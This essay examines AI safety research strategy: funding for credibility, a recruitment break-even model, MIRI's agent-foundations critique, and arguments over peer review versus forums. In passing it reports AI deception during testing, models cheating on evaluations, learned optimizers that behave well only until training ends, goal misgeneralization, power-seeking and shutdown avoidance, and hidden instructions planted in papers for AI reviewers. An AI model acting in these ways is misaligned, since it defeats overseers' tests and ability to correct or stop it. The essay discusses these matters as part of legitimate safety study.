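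Its early grants followed this reasoning. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) justified $5.6 million for a centre under Russell because it would help establish AI safety as a research field and make the subject easier to learn about and work on. Explaining a $2.4 million grant in Montreal, Open Philanthropy (2017) emphasised that Yoshua Bengio's group was among the world's leading deep learning laboratories. Readers who already worried about AI saw the choice the same way. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought the "really good news" was that somebody as credible as Bengio would lead the work.

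Credentials had already influenced funders. In early 2015, a number of eminent researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which linked to a document that discussed losing control of advanced AI among many other topics. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the signatories meant to endorse that particular worry. If they did, its staff saw a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, the staff thought that people well placed to examine the risk might be failing to do so, which was also a reason for concern. Because this reasoning leads to the same conclusion either way, it is not strong evidence about the risk itself.

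### Christiano on who works in the field

Even a successful recruitment drive might be a mistake if it made AI arrive sooner. Christiano discussed this trade-off with Robert Wiblin in a 2019 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces the exchange. Wiblin had suggested that somebody who was good at machine learning but couldn't yet get a job in safety should take an ordinary AI job and switch later. Christiano thought this was basically right. He said that a world with twice as many people in AI, half of whom really cared about the long term, "sounds like a good trade."

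He thought the main downside would be less time to work on alignment before powerful systems arrived. He considered an average piece of AI research roughly neutral for the long term, because it brings forward both the dangers and the means of dealing with them. A field in which many people care about the long term should handle problems better, and he expected that benefit to outweigh the lost time. He added that the first such people to join would probably do more good, relative to the harm, than later ones.

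Wiblin wondered whether this would still matter in 10 or 20 years, if the whole field had come to share their concerns by then. Christiano agreed that machine learning researchers are very interested in obvious problems, and that any real danger would become more obvious over time. But he thought that people's beliefs about AI were changing faster than the field's implicit values. Two researchers can agree that a system has a fault and still disagree about whether to delay a useful product to fix it. If the people who cared most about the long term all avoided machine learning, the field would keep making those decisions differently from how they would.

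Christiano's trade supports the credibility strategy less than it first appears to. He was discussing people who already care about the long term and go into machine learning, whereas the strategy is meant to attract people who may not care yet. If hardly anyone in the original field cared, nearly every newcomer would have to care for half of the doubled field to do so. If only one newcomer in five cared, the share would be about 10 percent. Christiano also said he would be happier still if the people he had in mind skipped ordinary machine learning and thought directly about how to make the long term go well. And he agreed with Wiblin that people who temporarily take a neutral job may persuade themselves that it is valuable and never leave.

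Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, disagreed about the downside. He thought a general speedup in AI progress would be bad news, and he didn't share Christiano's belief that things had a reasonably good chance of turning out fine without any effort from people focused on the long term. Someone with his views would want far more from each recruit.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

A simple model illustrates how many recruits the strategy needs. Its numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured the real ones.

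A researcher can spend a year on the most relevant safety work available, which counts as 1, or on publishable work with a lower relevance *r*. If she chooses the publishable work, she gives up 1 − *r*. In return, her year brings in *n* counterfactual recruits, meaning people who work on safety because of the credibility strategy and would not have done so otherwise. Each recruit works for *y* years, and a share *q* of that work is relevant. The choice breaks even when the recruits' relevant work equals what she gave up:

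*n* × *q* × *y* = 1 − *r*

Suppose her publishable work is 0.4 times as relevant as the best alternative, so she gives up 0.6 of a year. The table gives the number of recruits she needs under different assumptions about what they do. The last column multiplies this number by five, for a doctoral student who spends five years on publishable work.

| Relevant share of recruits' work (*q*) | Years each recruit works (*y*) | Recruits needed per year of publishable work (*n*) | Recruits needed over a five-year doctorate |
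|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 20 |

The strategy looks easy to justify in the top row, since a student whose papers start a small research topic might well draw in one or two people who stay for a decade. Few students could bring in the 20 people that the bottom row requires. The two lower rows differ mainly in what the recruits choose to work on.

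Showing that a paper was irrelevant does not settle whether it was worth publishing if it also attracted people who went on to do relevant work. Critics often complain that the published work is useless. In the middle row, if they were right and *r* fell to zero, the researcher would need about 1.7 recruits a year instead of 1. The number needed increases more, fourfold, when *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

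Hendrycks and Woodside would dispute the starting assumption as well. They thought experiments on existing systems were often a better route to safety than theory, so they would put *r* close to 1 for well-chosen problems. At *r* = 0.9, the requirement in the middle row is only one recruit for every six years of work. On that view, pursuing credibility sacrifices almost no safety progress, and a researcher indifferent to prestige might choose the same topic.

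Most of the evidence on *q* comes from particular research areas, such as robustness and interpretability, but one review offers a rough hint about publications as a whole. It covered peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023, and according to Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, only a very small fraction of them dealt explicitly with extinction. This does not prove that *q* is low, since researchers can write a paper with far more powerful systems in mind without dwelling on extinction, as Amodei did with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

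### What the calculation leaves out

The model includes no harm from irrelevant work, but some recruits will do capabilities research, which mainly makes AI systems more able. Let *c* be the harm from an average year of a recruit's work, in the same units as the benefit. The condition then becomes *n* × *y* × (*q* − *c*) = 1 − *r*. With *q* at 0.2, *y* at 3 and *c* at 0.1, the researcher needs two recruits a year instead of one. If *c* reaches 0.2, the harm cancels the benefit and no number of recruits is enough.

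Christiano's belief that ordinary AI work is roughly neutral implies that *c* is close to zero, and Bensinger's worry about faster progress implies that it is higher. Neither offered a measurement. The project proposal *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* noted that, as far as its author knew, nobody had evaluated the question thoroughly. It suggested that safety researchers might be relaxed about it partly because they wanted to continue their own research. That concern applies strongly to the credibility strategy, since a researcher who follows it gets the publications and the career whether or not safety improves.

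Recruits also differ enormously in how much they contribute. Hendrycks and Woodside found that the top 1 percent of papers published in 2016 at a dozen leading AI conferences had received more than half of the citations, while the bottom half had received less than 3 percent. Citations measure influence, not usefulness for safety, but if safety research is nearly as uneven, the quality of the average recruit is a poor guide to the outcome. One exceptional person could justify years of unremarkable papers even when a hundred ordinary recruits might not.

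Deciding who counts as a recruit is harder still. According to "Pragmatic AI Safety", Hendrycks entered AI already wanting to reduce existential risk, so he does not count. Many others work on robustness because companies need reliable products, and would have done so without any campaign for credibility. Tech Policy Press linked the steady growth in safety publications since 2016 to the spread of machine learning into critical uses, which would have happened anyway. Counting everyone in the field as a recruit would make *n* far too large.

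Other omissions make the strategy look worse than it may be. A recruit who becomes a professor brings in students, and the model counts none of their work. In 2021 the Berkeley centre received a further $12 million to expand student training as well as research, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The model also leaves out researchers who never work on safety but stop mocking it, approve a colleague's grant or listen when somebody warns of a danger. Changing the attitudes of such people was a large part of Hendrycks and Woodside's purpose.

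Whether this trade is worthwhile could depend on when dangerous systems arrive. The researcher gives up relevant work now, while her recruits contribute only after years of training. If the systems arrive soon, a recruit who might have worked for ten years has time for only two or three. If they arrive much later, the work she gave up might have become obsolete anyway, while her recruits would still be working.

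The model also assumes that researchers can identify the most relevant work and compare everything else with it. Hendrycks and Woodside thought they could judge this well enough by running experiments on existing systems. Researchers who believed that alignment first needed a new theory disagreed with them about which work was most relevant.

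## The agent-foundations objection: approval selects the wrong problems

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agency and reasoning are, done in the belief that alignment needs this theory first. People who hold this belief mostly reject the trade Hendrycks and Woodside proposed. They think very little publishable safety research would help with a dangerous system, so recruiting more people to produce it does little good. MIRI has long been the centre of agent foundations, and the objection comes mainly from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has made a related argument.

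### What the theory is for

Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, called the purpose of MIRI's research "deconfusion", which meant making people able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could think clearly about it, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares believed that AI researchers were still confused about what it means for a machine to "optimise" something, or for its makers to "aim" it. He thought they could build a very powerful system while still confused, just as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, but he doubted that they could control it.

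MIRI's best-known result of this kind is logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, someone might assign a probability of one in ten to a distant digit of pi being 7, although the digit is already fixed. Soares valued the theory because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of the subject, but he didn't expect machine learning researchers to use it.

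Results like this are awkward to publish. Soares knew of no venue in AI where a researcher could report becoming a little less confused, and he pointed out that the answer to a confusion usually sounds obvious once someone states it.

### Faults that today's systems may not have

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI ruin*, a 2022 MIRI essay, that the worst problems may not appear until a system is already dangerous. Developers cannot let an AI do lethal things and correct it afterwards. They have to train it while it is too weak to do serious harm, then rely on its good behaviour lasting as it becomes more capable. But, as in Karnofsky's example of the tampered sensor, a weak system may lack some of the faults that matter. For instance, it cannot deliberately deceive its programmers until it understands that they are checking its behaviour and what they hope to see. Once it understands this, it may pass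 their tests because it knows what they are looking for.

Soares expected a dangerous moment he called the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities would suddenly start to work across many new areas but the goals its makers had trained into it would not carry over. He compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but when people became clever enough they invented birth control. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares examined how each of about a dozen research plans would deal with this moment. He concluded that most either avoided the problem or assumed it would not arise. The piece includes dialogues, most of which he wrote himself, and he warned that he might have misrepresented the people in them.

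One exchange in the post is real correspondence about a clear case of reframing. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who had worked with MIRI, and his colleague Rebecca Gorman wanted an AI to revise its goals correctly as its understanding of the world improved. They started with image classifiers. Their benchmark trained a program on pictures of faces with words written on them, in which the expression always matched the word. These pictures did not show whether the task was to classify the face or the text. The benchmark then gave the program unlabelled pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". A good program would detect that its training fitted two different goals and prompt a person to choose the right one.

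Soares thought this was a sensible tool that it would be embarrassing not to try, but he could not see how it would help anyone make a far more capable system pursue a chosen goal. Bensinger compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Armstrong answered that, after many years of working on the theory, he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had, perhaps temporarily, "run their course". He expected experiments to produce the next theoretical insights. Armstrong had spent much of his career on the hard version of the problem, so it is difficult to attribute his view to a failure to understand it.

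Yudkowsky accepted that researchers could try to produce dangerous faults deliberately in weaker systems. To succeed, they would have to foresee the faults, reproduce all the important ones, and find remedies that still worked in a stronger system. More of this looks possible now than in 2022, given the models that cheat on METR's tests and the Anthropic model that went on to deceive people. But Yudkowsky had already guessed that deception might arise about midway through the list of problems, in which case roughly half of them would appear after it. Experiments on present models can help with the earlier problems, but they don't show how many will come later.

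### How a field fills with easy problems

Yudkowsky thought that nearly everyone in AI safety chose problems "on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success". In a September 2021 online chat, which MIRI released as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he had already said that people like projects they know will work and lead to a publishable paper, and that this preference excludes real research from the start. He made exceptions for a few people, including Christiano and Olah, who both co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He thought that Christiano's ideas were all wrong but were at least attempts at a foundation, and that Olah was moving towards something important, but far too slowly.

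Wentworth offered a fuller explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), using the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months of funding. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, even when its sensors can be fooled. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy work. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges them. He produces some small results, so he feels encouraged and his funders renew the grant. After many such cases, most of the people left in the field are working on problems like Bob's.

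Nobody in this story is vain or dishonest. Bob may sincerely believe that debate is the best approach, and Alice leaves for a good reason. Wentworth added a less charitable explanation for why some people never properly start on a hard problem. His third invented researcher, Carol, briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She then tells herself that partial progress will be useful, or that future AI systems will do the rest. He also suggested that the head of an AI company who consulted two safety thinkers would adopt whichever one's views could be read as letting the company keep racing.

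Wentworth admitted that the selection story would be equally true if the easy problems were the right ones. He assumed they were not, and referred readers to his earlier posts and to Soares's for the argument. So his account explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that AI safety has. It also applies beyond peer review, because Bob survives by pleasing his funders and himself. A researcher who gave up on conferences and lived on foundation grants would face much the same pressure.

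In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Benjamin Hoffman worried that respectable work would crowd out the rest. He noted that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Russell's Berkeley centre combined. He thought talented people who had just heard about AI risk would now find a famous laboratory that mostly did capabilities research, and would have trouble finding the groups working on the long-term problem. One commenter defended the arrangement by saying that MIRI had often struggled to get a hearing, and that people would take the same ideas more seriously from an organisation that also did excellent AI research. This is the argument for the credibility strategy, and it answers Hoffman only if the famous laboratory promotes the same ideas.

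### Mistaking activity for progress

A field can survive many easy papers if its members can tell which ones matter, but Yudkowsky thought that people in AI safety couldn't. He wrote that a billion dollars of new funding would mostly produce noise, which would drown out whatever progress people were making elsewhere. In the break-even calculation, he believed that *q*, the relevant share of a recruit's work, was close to zero, and that each extra recruit did some harm. If he is right, no number of recruits can justify the strategy.

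Soares saw the same danger in the changing use of the word "alignment", which he wanted to reserve for the problem of directing a system with very general abilities. He complained that people were studying some local feature of current models and calling that alignment. They could then persuade themselves that alignment was easy, because training a language model to answer moral questions is no harder than training it to explain jokes.

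Soares's criticism was less sweeping than Yudkowsky's. He endorsed interpretability research, though he thought most of it aimed too low, and was "slightly pleasantly surprised" by how many of the plans on his list touched on the hard problems. In a companion post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he said he was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the parts he considered unavoidable, not because he thought the problem was extraordinarily difficult. A few dozen more people working on the hard problems would therefore partly answer his complaint.

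The wish for approval may affect how researchers think as well as which projects survive. Soares reported in 2018 that MIRI's researchers did not realise how much they attended to how their work would look to outsiders until they tried meeting behind closed doors. He also admitted that every paper he had written for academic publication did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about. This is limited evidence from people at one institute who already distrusted academic incentives. The remark about his papers also concerns how he presented his results, not which problems he chose.

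### MIRI's own publications

MIRI had once been more involved in machine learning. In the summer of 2016, MIRI (2016) told its newsletter readers that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". People at its summer colloquium had just built test environments for OpenAI's reinforcement learning software, much as the paper recommended. In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second research agenda, on the alignment of advanced machine learning systems. MIRI (2016) assigned half its research team to the new agenda and kept the other half on agent foundations.

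Its researchers also published in academic venues. The 2016 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which is peer-reviewed and more mathematical than NeurIPS, accepted a paper on how agents can reason about other agents that are reasoning about them. It also accepted "Safely Interruptible Agents", which MIRI (2016) described as a collaboration between Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. Orseau and Armstrong asked how people could interrupt a learning program without teaching it to avoid or seek interruption. They showed that one common learning method already has this property and that another needs only a small change. They also showed how to give the property to an ideal learner that no real computer could run, in deterministic environments that a computer could simulate.

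This paper weakens the claim that reviewers will not accept papers on core problems, because MIRI regards shutdown as one of them. Yudkowsky later praised Armstrong's work on formalising the shutdown problem, but did not think anyone had solved it. In his 2022 essay, he wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people switch it off.

Two years after the UAI papers, MIRI made its research private by default. Soares said that the institute was in a hurry, that writing for outsiders took time, and that its ideas were too unfinished to be of much use to others. He was more concerned that a real theory of alignment might make AI more capable. He thought it would be safe to publish a discovery like interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed limits on a computer's rounding errors but doesn't make anything run faster. But a new idea might instead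 resemble probability theory, which helped people invent modern machine learning, and nobody could know in advance which it would be. Researchers who worried about this had begun to avoid whole areas of thought, and said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess new researchers, get outside criticism and persuade donors. MIRI could accept these drawbacks partly because others had taken over the work of winning support. He wrote that outreach could be very valuable, but that it already made up a large majority of the research motivated by concern about advanced AI. MIRI was also less constrained by funding than before. So MIRI, one of the main critics of the credibility strategy, benefited from other groups pursuing it.

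Soares also had a different theory of how a field becomes credible. He thought that AI risk had begun to spread among machine learning scientists only after its advocates had removed most of the confusion from their arguments, because good scientists can "smell nonsense". On this view, respect follows clear thinking, as it did after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But scientists can't respect thinking that a field keeps private. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 and kept private had largely failed. MIRI therefore could not cite this programme as proof of what researchers achieve without reviewers, though the failure doesn't show that reviewers would have helped.

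### Two core ideas that reached the main conferences

Two ideas that agent-foundations researchers consider central did reach the mainstream machine learning conferences. One began at MIRI, which told donors in 2018 to expect a paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors called "The Inner Alignment Problem", released in 2019 as "Risks from Learned Optimization". The paper considers what happens if training produces a program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Because training selects the program for its behaviour, its goal could differ from the one its designers rewarded yet produce the same behaviour during training. The program might even understand that it was in training, and behave well only until the training ended.

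At ICML in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments on a simpler version of the problem that worries Soares. They called it goal misgeneralization, in which a program keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. One experiment used CoinRun, a game that any doctoral student could set up, in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

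The experiment leaves out the most alarming part of the theory. The CoinRun program need not contain a goal in any deep sense or do any planning, and it wasn't hiding its intentions. Varying the coin's position during training makes the mistake much rarer, but Yudkowsky expected such patches to fail in a system clever enough to think in new ways. So the experiment translated only part of the theory. Even that took both theorists, who supplied the idea in a long conceptual paper, and experimenters, who later found a version they could test.

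The other idea is the one behind Bostrom's paperclip factory, which the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) put informally as "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources". In 2021 NeurIPS accepted "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", in which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version. They measured the power that an agent has in a state *s* by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

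POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from there onwards. *γ*, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the agent gets regardless of what it does next, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step.

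Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk to a junction, where it must choose one of three rooms to stay in permanently. The reward for each state is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The switched-off state then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. If the robot gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present, it will stay on whenever one of the rooms is the best of the four final outcomes, which happens in three cases out of four. Turner and colleagues proved that the same reasoning holds in a much wider class of situations where one choice keeps more options open than another.

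Their theorem is about optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible. Training seldom produces such policies, as they cautioned in the paper. Turner later criticised people who cited the theorem as evidence that trained systems would seek power. He had come to think that reward shapes what a system learns but does not necessarily become its goal.

This history counts against the claim that reviewers reject the hard problems, since NeurIPS accepted a paper on one of them, posed in a form close to MIRI's own. It also shows a risk that Yudkowsky's complaint about easy papers does not cover, which is that publication at a respected venue can make a result about idealised agents sound like a finding about real AI systems. The referees could vouch for the proof, but not for what readers would later conclude from it about those systems.

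### The dispute over time and difficulty

In the 2021 chat, an anonymous participant told Yudkowsky that he underestimated the value of small problems, because people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky did not dispute that principle, but he suspected that the participant expected more time before dangerous systems arrived and thought alignment easier overall. Yudkowsky expected researchers to end up facing a lethal system that nobody could interpret, with many papers on small problems that had never led to anything larger.

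Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued with Yudkowsky about the same point later that year. According to *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a summary on a personal wiki, Ngo thought there would probably be a fairly long period in which people could study systems that were capable but not yet frightening, and use what they learned to align the frightening ones. Such a period would have surprised Yudkowsky. If Ngo is right, a series of modest papers on real models may be the best preparation. Researchers have since had many capable models to study, which favours Ngo so far, but nobody yet knows whether the lessons will carry over to much more capable ones.

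One can share this low opinion of current research without concluding that theory is the answer. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* agreed that the field was not on track and that methods relying on human supervision would fail once models surpassed people. But it described alignment as a machine learning problem that researchers could study scientifically as models improved, and it called for a far larger effort.

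About a year after Wentworth's post appeared, users of the forum LessWrong reviewed it. One gave it a negative score and argued that much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was a correct preference for problems people could make progress on. This reviewer repeated Leo Gao's comment that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people still do good work. Another reviewer found the post insightful but disagreed with its picture of research. This reviewer thought people with good taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the final problem.

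Gao's comment seems right as a reply to Yudkowsky's harshest remarks, since many weak papers do not by themselves show that a field has failed. It is less effective against Soares, who had counted the plans that would help if they succeeded and wanted more of them.

### Theory without outside judges

Agent foundations has its own selection problem. Alice left because she could tell she was getting nowhere, but a theorist who proves elegant results about idealised agents may feel progress every month without getting any closer to a safe machine. Machine learning researchers at least find out when a program fails. Soares conceded that MIRI's claims to have become less confused rested mostly on abstract argument, with few working demonstrations. Yudkowsky's complaint that the field cannot recognise real progress therefore applies to theory at least as strongly as to experiment.

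A small group that judges its own work can also share a mistake for years, or spend months rediscovering what economists or logicians already know. Peer review doesn't reliably prevent this, as the NeurIPS experiment showed, but it forces an author to convince someone who doesn't already agree. Soares found that people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it did the research, and he took this as a sign that they were gaining little from the papers. A good referee might have responded to the same misunderstanding by asking for a clearer paper.

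Wentworth proposed recruiting different people. He thought that progress on the core problems took roughly the ability and training of a postdoctoral physicist, and that the student clubs that supplied most newcomers rarely attracted anyone at that level. He wanted such people to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that the field's rewards would not pull them towards easier work. His model was ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory first held in Berkeley in 2024, where he met people who saw ways to approach the hard problems. But seeing an approach to a problem is weak evidence of being able to solve it. One of the LessWrong reviewers also reported that the people at ILIAD were divided over the post despite Wentworth's praise, and that one of them had accused him of not trying to understand the work he criticised.

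ILIAD's organisers have chosen a less complete separation. They started a journal, the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, to connect academic publishing with the online forums where much alignment theory appears. In 2025 they invited papers for a second issue alongside another conference in Berkeley that August. Editors of such a journal can find referees who know whether a proof about reasoning agents is new and correct. But machine learning hiring committees give the journal little weight, so a student who publishes there gets expert criticism but little help finding a job.

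## The case for publishing outside peer review

Many people who publish AI safety research on forums, preprint servers and company blogs generally want readers and critics but don't want to submit to conferences. They think conference review is slow and often careless, and that anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has better uses for the time. If they are right, safety researchers could skip conferences and still reach most of the people worth reaching.

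### Where safety researchers publish instead

LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, lets readers vote on posts and comment below them, often within hours. The people who built its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, thought an online forum could review work faster and more thoroughly than a conference or a journal. The Alignment Forum is more selective than LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article, newcomers have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, chiefly by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in the field isn't enough. The forum's gatekeepers therefore assess each newcomer but leave individual posts for readers to judge.

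Nobody assigns reviewers to forum posts, so even a careful post may get no thorough criticism. Under *Review AI Alignment posts*, one commenter doubted that extending LessWrong's review system to the forum would help much. The commenter said that existing comments seldom engaged with the details of a post, and that the typical commenter didn't know enough to judge a machine learning paper.

A preprint is a paper its authors put online before peer review, or instead of it. Machine learning researchers mostly use arXiv, a free server whose moderators reject material that doesn't look like research but do not referee the rest. A preprint looks like any other paper, and other researchers can cite it. Authors then advertise it in a thread of short posts on Twitter (now X), with the main result and a chart or two. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people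 have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference opens.

AI companies also publish safety research on their own blogs, where the company decides what appears. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and posts for anything unflattering. He said most of their comments concerned appearances rather than the quality of the work, and that researchers avoided some projects because they expected to be refused permission to publish. Companies can apply these checks to conference papers as well as blog posts, so the checks are a reason to distrust company research in general and don't favour either side in the dispute over peer review.

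### Delay and poor reviewing

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world." By the time a paper about a model's faults comes out, the developer may have replaced the model.

Preprints remove most of this delay, because the main conferences let authors post a paper online while it is under review. Hobbhahn's complaint is therefore a good reason to post a paper before the conference decides, but a weaker reason never to submit it. Even with a preprint, authors who submit still have to answer reviewers, revise, and often start again at the next conference after a rejection.

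That labour is harder to justify when the reviews are poor. Reviewing is difficult, unpaid and more or less compulsory, and Transformer reported that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from chatbots. Human reviewers were already inconsistent in the NeurIPS experiment, and authors get even less from the process when a reviewer hasn't read the paper.

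Some researchers object to writing anything at length. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that somebody who expects AGI within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." That objection would apply to a careful forum post almost as much as to a conference paper.

### Krueger, Byrnes and Manheim

David Krueger, a machine learning professor then at Cambridge, started the best-known argument about this with a short LessWrong post in 2023. It was a stylised account of several conversations with safety researchers outside universities. He had told them to write up their work properly and try to publish it in machine learning venues. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Krueger replied that they were missing strangers with useful expertise, and that advances in AI were making many more machine learning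 researchers take the risks seriously. They agreed, but said they didn't know how to write such papers, and then that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. He concluded that funders should make grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and assess.

Krueger also suspected, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects a group's research from competition. Newcomers have to come and talk to the group, and more skilled researchers don't turn up to show that the work is wrong or to do it better. One commenter replied that anyone can follow a link and read a forum post. Another thought that researchers might be right about the costs of publishing, or might exaggerate them because formatting papers and answering referees is boring. Krueger said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. His point doesn't depend on them, because researchers whose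 likely critics never read the forum escape competition whether or not they mean to.

Steven Byrnes, who had then been working full-time on alignment for two years, gave the fullest defence of staying outside peer review. He divided a researcher's work into figuring things out, explaining the results to people already worried about existential risk, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. He agreed that the last task was worth some effort, but thought that academics such as Krueger were doing it all the time and that good ideas would reach the wider field through them. He estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would reduce the amount of the other two kinds of work they did by half or more. The loss would be greater if the prospect of review changed which problem they chose, which also worried the agent-foundations researchers.

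Byrnes offered his own experience as evidence. Much of his work concerned the brain, but he had published no peer-reviewed neuroscience. Instead, he wrote posts that neuroscientists could follow without knowing the vocabulary of AI safety, and emailed the scientists whose work he discussed to ask for comments. He was confident that more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on journal papers. Sometimes an author told him that he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their paper closely.

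David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, answered that researchers were doing the wrong calculation, because publication is a public good and most of its benefit goes to people other than the author. Suppose a paper would take six months to write and do nothing for its author's career, but would save each of twenty strangers a month of work. The author has no selfish reason to write it, though it would save the field a net 14 months of work. If most researchers face choices like this, they will publish too little, and Manheim thought that they were doing so.

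His argument is a good answer to researchers who say they are too busy, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, who was trying to count the benefit to everyone. The research that an author gives up in those six months would have been a public good too. If it would have saved the field 30 months of work, the author should do the research instead. Neither man had measurements of such savings, and the answer must vary between projects. Byrnes used this uncertainty to oppose Krueger's proposal about grants, since a funder who required papers from everyone would overrule people who knew their own projects better.

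Manheim also doubted that many people could copy Byrnes, whom he called unusually proactive. Byrnes had a doctorate, and a younger researcher without one would find it harder to be taken seriously by email. Manheim worried too that researchers who never face a reviewer can easily fool themselves into believing they are making progress, when a reviewer would quickly show that the work duplicated something they hadn't read or that they hadn't thought it through.

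Byrnes and Manheim agreed on more than their exchange may suggest. Byrnes thought a preprint was sometimes a great choice, and Manheim recommended starting with one. Manheim also accepted that researchers put too much effort into looking productive, and complained that many didn't even write clear forum posts. The two still disagreed about sending the finished paper to referees.

### A small community judging its own work

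Transformer described a community in which the same people fund, carry out, read and praise the research, and often live together. The article is somewhat more credible because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for much of the research that the article criticises. Alex Altair, who had recently been hiring for a small research team, told the magazine that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet." Anonymous reviewers would give such a stranger a fairer hearing.

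Academics in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods because they didn't take part in the main conferences. A reader of Krueger's post gave another example, LessWrong discussions that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as if the idea were new. A referee from the right field would probably have noticed that it wasn't, but so might any specialist who happened to read the discussions.

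A team of researchers quoted by Transformer feared that work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach apes language some 50 years ago. A small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers, and people who already expect rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. The comparison is a fair warning about groupthink but a poor argument for peer review, because some of the most famous claims about signing apes appeared in *Science* after review. Confidence in those claims collapsed in 1979, when Herbert Terrace rewatched videos of his own chimpanzee and concluded that it had mostly been imitating its teachers.

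Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, examined how this community produces its knowledge. They argued that people drawn to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money), to the very long-term future and to existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Its forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions support one another. In their imagined example, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, goes to work on language models at a technology company and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the forums, without needing to meet a well-informed person who disagrees.

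The study explains how a mistaken idea could survive in such a community, but it doesn't show whether any particular idea is mistaken. Economics also trains, hires and reviews its own people. Moving to academic publishing might not open the community up very much, since two studies of published papers found that researchers worked mostly within their own groups. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers and found that academics and company researchers formed separate clusters, although more than 95 percent of authors belonged to one connected network. The larger *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covered over 6,000 papers and found only fragile links between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination.

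### Disputes about review and disputes about writing

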